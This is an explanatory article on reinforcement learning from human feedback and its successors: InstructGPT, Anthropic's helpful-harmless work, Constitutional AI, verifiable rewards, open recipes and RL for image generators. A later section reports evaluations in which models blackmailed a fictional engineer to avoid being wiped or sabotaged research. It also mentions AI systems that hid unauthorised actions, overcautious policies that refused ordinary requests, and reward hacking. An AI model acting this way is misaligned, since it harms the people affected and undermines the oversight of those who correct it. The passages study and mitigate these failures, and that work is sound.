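Standard automatic measures could not have guided this training. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with raters 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on those from models trained with human feedback. The learned reward also had limits. The team trained several policies against an early reward model, some much more heavily than others, and asked people to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but heavy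 training made them so bad that the reward model's predictions went against people's choices. Gao and colleagues later measured this effect, known as overoptimization.

### From summaries to any request

Summarizing is a single task with fairly clear standards. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever a user asked, so they needed a wide range of requests. Most came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. Nearly half the requests were for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were for ideas. More than 96% were in English.

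People rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the team's contractors, about 40 people, made up the first prompts. They then supplied written answers and rankings as training data.

| Stage | What contractors supplied | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An example answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of four to nine replies | 6,623 | 26,584 |
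| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

The team trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Reinforcement learning for the largest policy used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

In the main test, contractors compared the models' replies to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

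These results held up in two further tests. Customers had written the original prompts for an instruction-following model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed. A separate group of contractors also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data, whereas the original judges might have favoured a model that had learned from their own choices, as in the copying episode.

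InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

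When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no improvement without that request. When the prompt asked for the most biased and offensive language possible, InstructGPT's text was more toxic than GPT-3's, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.29 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. During training, contractors had put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness, although they reversed that priority in the final tests.

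InstructGPT showed no significant improvement in social bias in tests using pairs of sentences that differed in a detail such as "he" or "she". An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT showed a larger difference in probability between the two sentences, though it did not consistently favour the stereotype.

InstructGPT could handle some requests that were rare in its training data. It wrote the French story about the frog and could answer questions about code, though it sometimes replied in English to a prompt in another language. It also went along with false premises instead of correcting them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with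 false premises.

### Losses on standard tests

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some things. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would tempt developers to skip such training. These are the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

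| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | With PPO | With PPO and the pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

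The last column shows the effect of a change to the training objective. Alongside reinforcement learning, the model also continued its original training on ordinary text. The policy π then maximises

E[r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )] + γ · E_pretrain[log π(z)]

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) rises with the probability the policy gives that passage. The team set γ, the weight on this second part, to 27.8. Each update included eight such passages for every reply.

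This recovered most of the losses, and contractors liked the replies about as much as before. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and translation, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and on SQuAD when the prompt had none. The researchers warned that more training on web text could bring back some undesirable behavior.

The team also tried a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model. Even with β at 100 times its normal value, the scores on SQuAD and DROP didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty measures change only in the policy's replies to customers' prompts. A model can keep those replies close to its old ones and still lose skills that the prompts rarely require, whereas the pretraining data covers a much wider range of text.

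### Was it the comparisons or the demonstrations?

InstructGPT learned from example answers as well as rankings, so its success alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. The closest test compares it with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Contractors preferred that model to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, so the example answers clearly helped, but they preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time.

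That comparison isn't quite fair to demonstrations, because InstructGPT had more human data, and the data was more like the test. The supervised model learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote nearly nine-tenths of them, and many repeated an instruction with different worked examples. The reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of which came from customers, as did all the test prompts. A fairer experiment would have spent the same number of hours on example answers alone. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run such an experiment for summaries but couldn't afford it, since their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours.

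A large number of examples is not enough if they are the wrong kind. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-3 on public collections that turn standard language tests into instructions, using about a million examples from FLAN for one and about a million from T0 for the other. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions also did slightly worse than the model trained on the contractors' 13,000 examples. Public collections favour tasks with answers that a program can mark, such as classification, whereas more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or ideas.

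Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the strongest case for demonstrations in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style to use with users. If so, a few good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

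People then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 58% against Google's Bard. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples that another model had generated. In experiments with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but adding more examples alone might not help.

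This is good evidence that a strong pretrained model needs few examples to become a usable assistant, but weaker evidence against RLHF, because the competing models differed in much more than their final training. These figures also count ties in LIMA's favour, and people still strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. Human preferences also influenced LIMA's training data. Two-fifths of its examples came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and Zhou and colleagues took only top answers with a score of at least 10 from users' votes. LIMA was also less reliable with dangerous requests, responding safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent after training on 13 such examples.

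Later work suggests that the hypothesis holds better for style than for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked far better for school mathematics and multi-step questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews related studies and similarly suggests that much of the difference between a pretrained model and a chatbot lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but that differences in reasoning ability may be less superficial.

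But the mathematics result may mean either that the 1,000 examples taught the model something new or that they showed it how to use what it already knew. Either way, a polite, well-organised answer is a poor guide to whether a model can solve the problem, and people who compare chatbots on general requests may not notice when it can't.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues described the model as shaped by the wishes of several groups, and were careful not to say that they had trained it on "human values". The first group was the contractors, who were paid to write the answers and rank the replies under OpenAI's instructions. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

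OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own contacts. A customer may also want something that is bad for its users, such as a chatbot that keeps them talking for as long as possible. The contractors saw only the prompt, so they couldn't tell where the reply would be used.

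The researchers said they had shown that the method could fit a model to a particular group's preferences for a particular use, but they didn't argue that any of these people were the right ones to ask. The experiment with separate contractors supports their claim about the method, but only for people hired through the same companies. It provides little evidence about anyone who would have written different instructions.

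### Helpfulness against harmlessness

InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even when the request was harmful. A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attempt to train for both qualities. Crowd-workers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse one in training.

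The two sets of choices conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, as did one trained only on the harmlessness data at picking the more helpful reply. Training on a mixture largely solved this, particularly for large models, which were probably better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost only 1.5%.

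Even so, some early policies were so cautious that they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a model can score very well on harmful requests just by declining to answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

Their method of collecting data made this worse. Workers always picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there, so it steadily deteriorated. The model learned what to avoid, but the comparisons hardly ever included a really good response to a dangerous request. The researchers had hoped for something like a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement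 learning, and advised others to have workers choose the best reply instead.

Anthropic's team also collected new comparisons as its models improved. For about five weeks, it retrained the reward model and policy roughly once a week and had workers converse with the new policies. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more data, the team trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. Workers clearly preferred the one whose data included conversations with the newer models.

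These experiments help answer two questions that InstructGPT had left open. Anthropic's team used no demonstrations by contractors, only a form of training that imitates the effect of a good prompt, so models can evidently learn to follow instructions mostly from comparisons. The alignment tax also isn't inevitable. Small models got worse on standard tests after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all of them when the prompt contained no worked examples. The two companies mostly used different tests. On HellaSwag, which both used, reinforcement learning without the pretraining term lowered InstructGPT's score, while Anthropic's larger models improved, and neither paper establishes why.

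Bai and colleagues let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced 80% of the data. The workers were told to reward honesty but rarely checked facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. Anthropic later replaced people's judgements of harmfulness with those of a model that follows written principles, a method it named Constitutional AI.

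### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. In its announcement, the company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI added these to the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue. Trainers also ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model.

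ChatGPT used a newer model than the original GPT-3 and let users ask follow-up questions and object to answers. OpenAI's announcement gave no measurements like those in the InstructGPT paper, so it is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from human feedback rather than the better model, the chat format or the price.

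## What human feedback does in language-model training today

Language-model training still resembles the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline, and treat newer sources of reward as extensions of it. The biggest change is that people judge fewer of the replies themselves. For many requests, another language model now compares the replies, following principles that people wrote. For mathematics and code, a program often checks the answer, without using anyone's preferences.

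### An AI judge with written principles

Anthropic introduced the first substitute in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company wanted to train a harmless model without asking people to read and rank thousands of harmful replies, so it wrote 16 short principles and had a language model apply them.

The method starts with a model already trained on people's comparisons to be helpful, so it will answer a request for help with a burglary. Developers show the model its answer and one of the principles, and instruct it to criticise the answer using that principle. The model then rewrites the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

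The fine-tuned model next writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A judge model sees both, labelled A and B, with a principle and the question of which reply fits it better. The probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" become the training label. If it gives A 80%, the reward model's loss is

−0.8 · log P(A preferred) − 0.2 · log P(B preferred)

If the AI judge gives response A an 80% probability of being better than response B, the reward model's training loss is smallest when it scores A log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher than B. A single human choice doesn't show how close the decision was. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and Anthropic's researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

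People still supplied some of the feedback. The reward model learned from about 183,000 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. Overoptimization also persisted, since policies trained for too long started adding stock phrases of reassurance to their replies.

Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared human and AI judges directly. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI comparisons to those from a supervised model 71% of the time. The figure for a policy trained on human comparisons was 73%, and people had no preference between the two policies. Summaries are a favourable case because the judge is given the source text. An AI judge that can't answer a question correctly has much the same limitation as the crowd-workers who couldn't recognise hard misconceptions.

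OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) trains a model to recall the company's written safety rules without being shown them. The model first answers prompts that include the rules and reasons about which ones apply. A judge model, which also has the rules, filters out the poor answers. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge model provides the reward.

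*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) classes such judgements as "AI-generated" rather than human-provided rewards. The distinction is not sharp, because the judge learned from text that people wrote, in most cases also from people's comparisons, and it applies rules that somebody at the company chose.

### A program that checks the answer

The second substitute is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the Allen Institute for AI named in *Tülu 3* (2024). It drops the reward model for any task where a program can check the answer.

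Suppose the policy has to work out the price of twelve pens when three cost £2. It writes four solutions, which end in 8, 8, 6 and 8. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the stored correct answer and returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. With GRPO, the tokens in the three correct solutions get an advantage of 0.58, and those in the wrong one get −1.73. For code, the program runs the solution against a set of tests, and for a word limit, it counts the words.

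DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this kind of training raised a pretrained model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any supervised fine-tuning first. The company avoided learned reward models for this work because the model being trained tends to exploit them over long training runs.

However, a checker rewards only the properties it tests. The same DeepSeek model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language and kept it because people preferred the result, although it made the model slightly less accurate. A program that checks only the final answer also gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and a policy can learn to pass weak tests without solving the problem.

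No program can check whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, so for general requests DeepSeek went back to a learned reward model, trained on 66,000 comparisons that one of its own models had judged. It used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that using it for longer led to overoptimization, even with an AI judge in place of a human one.

### Rubrics

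Many tasks have no single correct answer, but an expert can still say what a good one includes. A doctor, for example, could list what a reply to a medical question should contain. Developers therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and a judge model checks which criteria a reply meets. The total score can serve as a reward.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is a test rather than a training method, but it gives an idea of how much work expert feedback can take. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading replies, such as whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. The physicians also judged a sample of replies themselves so that OpenAI could measure how often its AI judge agreed with them.

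Here people put their effort into specifying what matters and checking the judge, and much less into choosing between replies. This makes the standard easier to inspect than a reward model's score. It also brings back some of the difficulty that comparisons were meant to avoid, because a policy will neglect whatever the physicians leave out.

### One recipe in full

*Tülu 3* is useful as an example because the Allen Institute published its data and code as well as the model. It starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. These are the approximate amounts for the version with 8 billion parameters:

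| Stage | Training data | Who or what supplied the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 940,000 prompts with answers | People and other language models |
| DPO | 270,000 comparisons | Language models, mainly GPT-4o |
| Verifiable rewards | 30,000 problems and instructions | A program |

The Allen Institute collected no new human comparisons. For a typical prompt in the DPO stage, four models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The reply with the highest average became the preferred one, and a lower-scoring reply the rejected one. The checkable material was about 7,500 school mathematics problems, 7,500 competition problems and 15,000 prompts with precise instructions.

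| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

AI comparisons produced most of the improvement here, including in mathematics. The last stage was small by later standards, so the table provides little evidence of what verifiable rewards can do at scale. The fall in safety seems to reflect the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic's team found in 2022.

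The recipe still depends indirectly on human preferences. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on human feedback, so the model's scores reflect what OpenAI's raters and users liked.

Later open recipes vary the same parts. *Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute, keeps the three stages, but for many of its comparisons it treats a large model's reply as better than a very small model's, without using a judge. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes reinforcement learning on just 3,995 checkable problems, chosen to be hard but within the model's ability. A later stage covers more than 20 kinds of task. For these, Alibaba used rules to check answers where possible, a model to compare replies with a reference answer where one existed, and a reward model trained on human preferences for everything else.

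### What the companies disclose

The largest American developers say much less. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a reward that combines a model trained on human preference data with a "critic", a language model that grades replies against rubrics. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among its techniques. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, and lists users and human trainers among the sources of data. None of the three documents gives the number of comparisons or the share that people made.

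Newer cards don't seem to give more detail about training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the cards as they come out, found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Anthropic's latest models and earlier ones (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic still lists human feedback among its training techniques, but a technique can stay on the list while its share of the training shrinks.

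*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, released in 2025, the great majority of the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats. Almost none of the data involved the model using tools, such as sending an email or running a program. Anthropic still uses a reward model trained on preferences, but has since changed a lot about the training around it.

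Human comparisons probably now matter most for tone, open-ended writing and the calibration of AI judges, because the open training recipes have no checker for these. No company has confirmed this.

### When chat training doesn't carry over

The gap in Claude 4's training data affected its behavior when Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that Kyle, an engineer, is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Claude 4, like many of the other models, sometimes blackmailed him.

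Kutasov and colleagues think such behaviour arose mostly because training had failed to cover it, rather than because training had accidentally rewarded it. They think that in a situation unlike its training chats, the model drew on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude, although the rate was still high when it was.

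To reduce misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the team generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. The researchers believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such a setting, as one would expect of a reward model far from its training data.

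Including better reasons in the training answers reduced misbehaviour far more than adding more examples of the right action. The team generated the transcripts with extra instructions to be open and respect rules, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to cheat. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

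A dataset of three million tokens worked as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, even though it contained no dilemmas for the AI. In its conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution, a much longer successor to the 16 principles, is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on revising answers against written principles, a technique Anthropic had introduced in 2022.

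The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than those trained on dilemmas. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the artificial dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

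Other methods worked without any demonstrations of chat behaviour. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of useless tools to ordinary harmful requests made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve somewhat faster during reinforcement learning.

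These results come from one company, mostly from its small and medium-sized models. Many of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it is quicker to run, but the team reports similar effects when it used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. It also warns that none of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

### How general the fixes are

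Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that fixes for narrower problems can also generalize. They had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on public tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three such tests for privacy violations.

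The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start made no difference. But each of these failures already had a good test, and the people who wrote it had decided what counted as a failure.

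Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice dataset, which stood out because the more direct approach had failed. The problem has also appeared outside fictional scenarios. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers, and that they have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

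Lindsey also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives human and AI judges that see only text less evidence, and they may reward a good answer without any sign of how the model reached it. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

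## Image generators and robots

Image generators suit human feedback well in some ways. They can make as many different pictures for a prompt as a developer wants, and almost anyone can say which of two pictures they prefer. But PPO, GRPO and DPO all use the probability of an output, and nobody can calculate the exact probability of a picture from most image generators. The main difficulty with robots is that every example of behaviour takes real time, somebody has to watch it, and a bad one can break something.

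### Removing noise in steps

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt and the current noisy picture to predict a slightly cleaner one, and the program adds a little fresh noise to that prediction. The picture is finished after perhaps 50 steps.

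Many different sequences of noisy pictures can lead to the same final picture. Its probability is the total over all of them, and there are far too many to add up. A single step is much simpler, because the program draws the next picture from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, μ, with a fixed spread, σ. The log probability of drawing picture x is

−‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²) + a constant

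where ‖x − μ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two pictures, number by number.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The model receives one reward, when the picture is finished, just as a language model does for a written reply.

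Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one spot in the picture, σ is 0.02, and the program randomly draws 0.52. If the finished picture scores well, training moves the prediction towards 0.52. Moving it to 0.51 makes the drawn value about 1.45 times as likely. DDPO does this for every number in the picture at every step and limits each update with PPO's clipping. Black and colleagues needed a clipping limit of 0.0001, much tighter than the 0.2 that worked for simulated robots.

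A simpler approach is to generate a batch of pictures and fine-tune the model on them, giving more weight to those with high scores. Black and colleagues compared this approach with DDPO on three tasks, and DDPO achieved higher rewards on all three with the same number of scored pictures. Two of the tasks were to make the picture's file as small or as large as possible, which is hard to request in a prompt because captions rarely mention file size. The third was to make pictures that scored highly for beauty, as judged by a model trained on human ratings.

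### Where the rewards come from

That score came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a very small reward model trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. An existing network, CLIP, turns the picture into an embedding, and the predictor converts the embedding into a score with a single layer, like the last layer of a text reward model. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score doesn't measure whether the picture shows what the user asked for.

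Other reward models score the picture and prompt together. ImageReward learned from people's assessments of pictures with their prompts. PickScore learned from comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset whose second version has about 900,000 pairs of pictures for 58,000 prompts, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025). Like the reward models for chatbots, these reward models are non-generative but are used to train generative models.

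Image generators trained with human feedback have faults similar to those of language models. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to score well on an aesthetics predictor, using prompts that named 45 common animals, and its pictures changed from realistic images to artistic drawings. Most of the top-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were artworks, so the model had probably learned that art scores well, whatever the prompt.

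In another experiment, an AI model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This AI feedback replaced human ratings. It worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the image generator never got right before this training. Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because every attempt would have scored equally badly, but the generator improved by training on easier prompts at the same time. When the prompts specified a number of animals, however, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and LLaVA apparently relied on the text instead of the number of turtles shown.

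DDPO has no KL penalty, and Black and colleagues dealt with such failures by choosing by eye the last saved version of the model before the pictures deteriorated. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed almost the same method in *DPOK*, but included a penalty. The divergence between two models' finished pictures is as hard to calculate as the probability of a picture, but they proved that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which are easy to calculate. Penalising that sum therefore limits how far the finished pictures can drift.

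Without the penalty, a model trained to draw a green rabbit could produce garish colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, the model scored highly on ImageReward and kept its score on the aesthetics predictor, which was not used in training. Fan and colleagues also asked eight people to compare sets of four pictures from this model with sets from one fine-tuned on a fixed collection of scored pictures. The raters consistently preferred the pictures from the model trained with reinforcement learning, both for matching the prompt and for quality. The test covered only four prompts, and the team had trained a separate model for each.

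Human feedback can correct an image generator's response to an ambiguous prompt. Before training, one generator usually responded to "Four roses" with pictures related to whiskey, because there is a whiskey brand of that name. The reward model ImageReward gave these pictures low scores, and after training the generator drew flowers.

### DPO without the probability of a picture

DPO compares the policy's probability for each output with the reference model's. It can't use DDPO's solution directly, because a dataset of comparisons contains finished pictures but not the noisy ones that led to them. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the probabilities with a measure of how well each model removes noise. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) justifies this using the standard lower bound on a picture's log probability, which rises as a weighted sum of the model's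 denoising errors falls. A model with smaller errors on a picture will therefore generally give it a higher probability.

In training, the program adds a random amount of noise to both pictures in a comparison. The policy and the reference model each try to predict the noise, and the program measures their squared errors. For each picture, the policy's improvement is

S = reference model's error − policy's error

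and the loss is

−log σ( k · (S_preferred − S_rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation, and k combines DPO's β with a weight for the amount of noise. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on both pictures, while the policy's is 0.08 on the preferred one and 0.11 on the rejected one. The improvements are 0.02 and −0.01, a difference of 0.03. If k is 50, the implied chance that a person chooses the preferred picture is 82%, and the loss is 0.20.

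As with text, the loss depends only on how much better the policy does on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. It can therefore fall even if the policy gets worse at both, provided it gets worse faster at the rejected one.

Wallace and colleagues used 851,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic to fine-tune the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They also tried comparisons made by an AI judge, which worked about as well as human ones, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). In a later test, reported in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), Diffusion-DPO raised the average ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.51 to 0.76, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 0.58. The aesthetic score stayed at 5.99, so the gain may have come mainly from following the prompt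 more closely.

These scores come from reward models, and so do many of the "win rates" in this field. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, for example, a win means that a reward model scored the trained model's picture above the original model's. If the reward model and the trained model share a fault, the win rate won't show it.

Alibaba used a version of Diffusion-DPO with new human judgements for its image generator, Qwen-Image. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that annotators chose the best and worst of several pictures generated from the same prompt. Diffusion-DPO isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't generate pictures and receive rewards for them during training, but it learns from human comparisons in much the same way as a chatbot trained with DPO.

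### Why flow models need added randomness

Many newer image generators, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are flow models. Training mixes a real picture with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and follows that direction backwards. Flow models usually need fewer steps than diffusion models. The program adds no noise along the way, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture.

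Different starting noise still gives different pictures, which can be compared. But each step has only one possible result, so there is no simple step probability to raise or lower, and the policy explores very little.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by making each step random. If t is the share of noise in the current picture x, h is the size of the step and v is the predicted direction, the ordinary step is

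x − h · v

and the random version is

x − h · v − h · (σ²/2t) · n + σ√h · ε

where n is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture and ε is fresh random noise. The step removes a little of the old noise and puts new noise in its place. The amounts are chosen so that, at every stage, the pictures follow the same distribution as before, at least when the steps are very small. With 40 steps, the team couldn't see any difference in quality. Each step now has a normal distribution, as in a diffusion model, and GRPO can use its probability.

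With too little noise, the reward rose slowly, and with far too much, the pictures were so bad that every reward was zero. The team also sped up training more than fourfold by generating each picture in a group of 24 in ten steps instead of 40, which left blurred details and odd colours. GRPO only needs the relative quality of the pictures in a group, and that was still clear from the rough versions.

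Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. One was for drawing the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, which a program checked with an object detector. Another was for spelling the words on a sign correctly. Both resemble the verifiable rewards used for mathematics. Only the third, PickScore, was trained on people's preferences.

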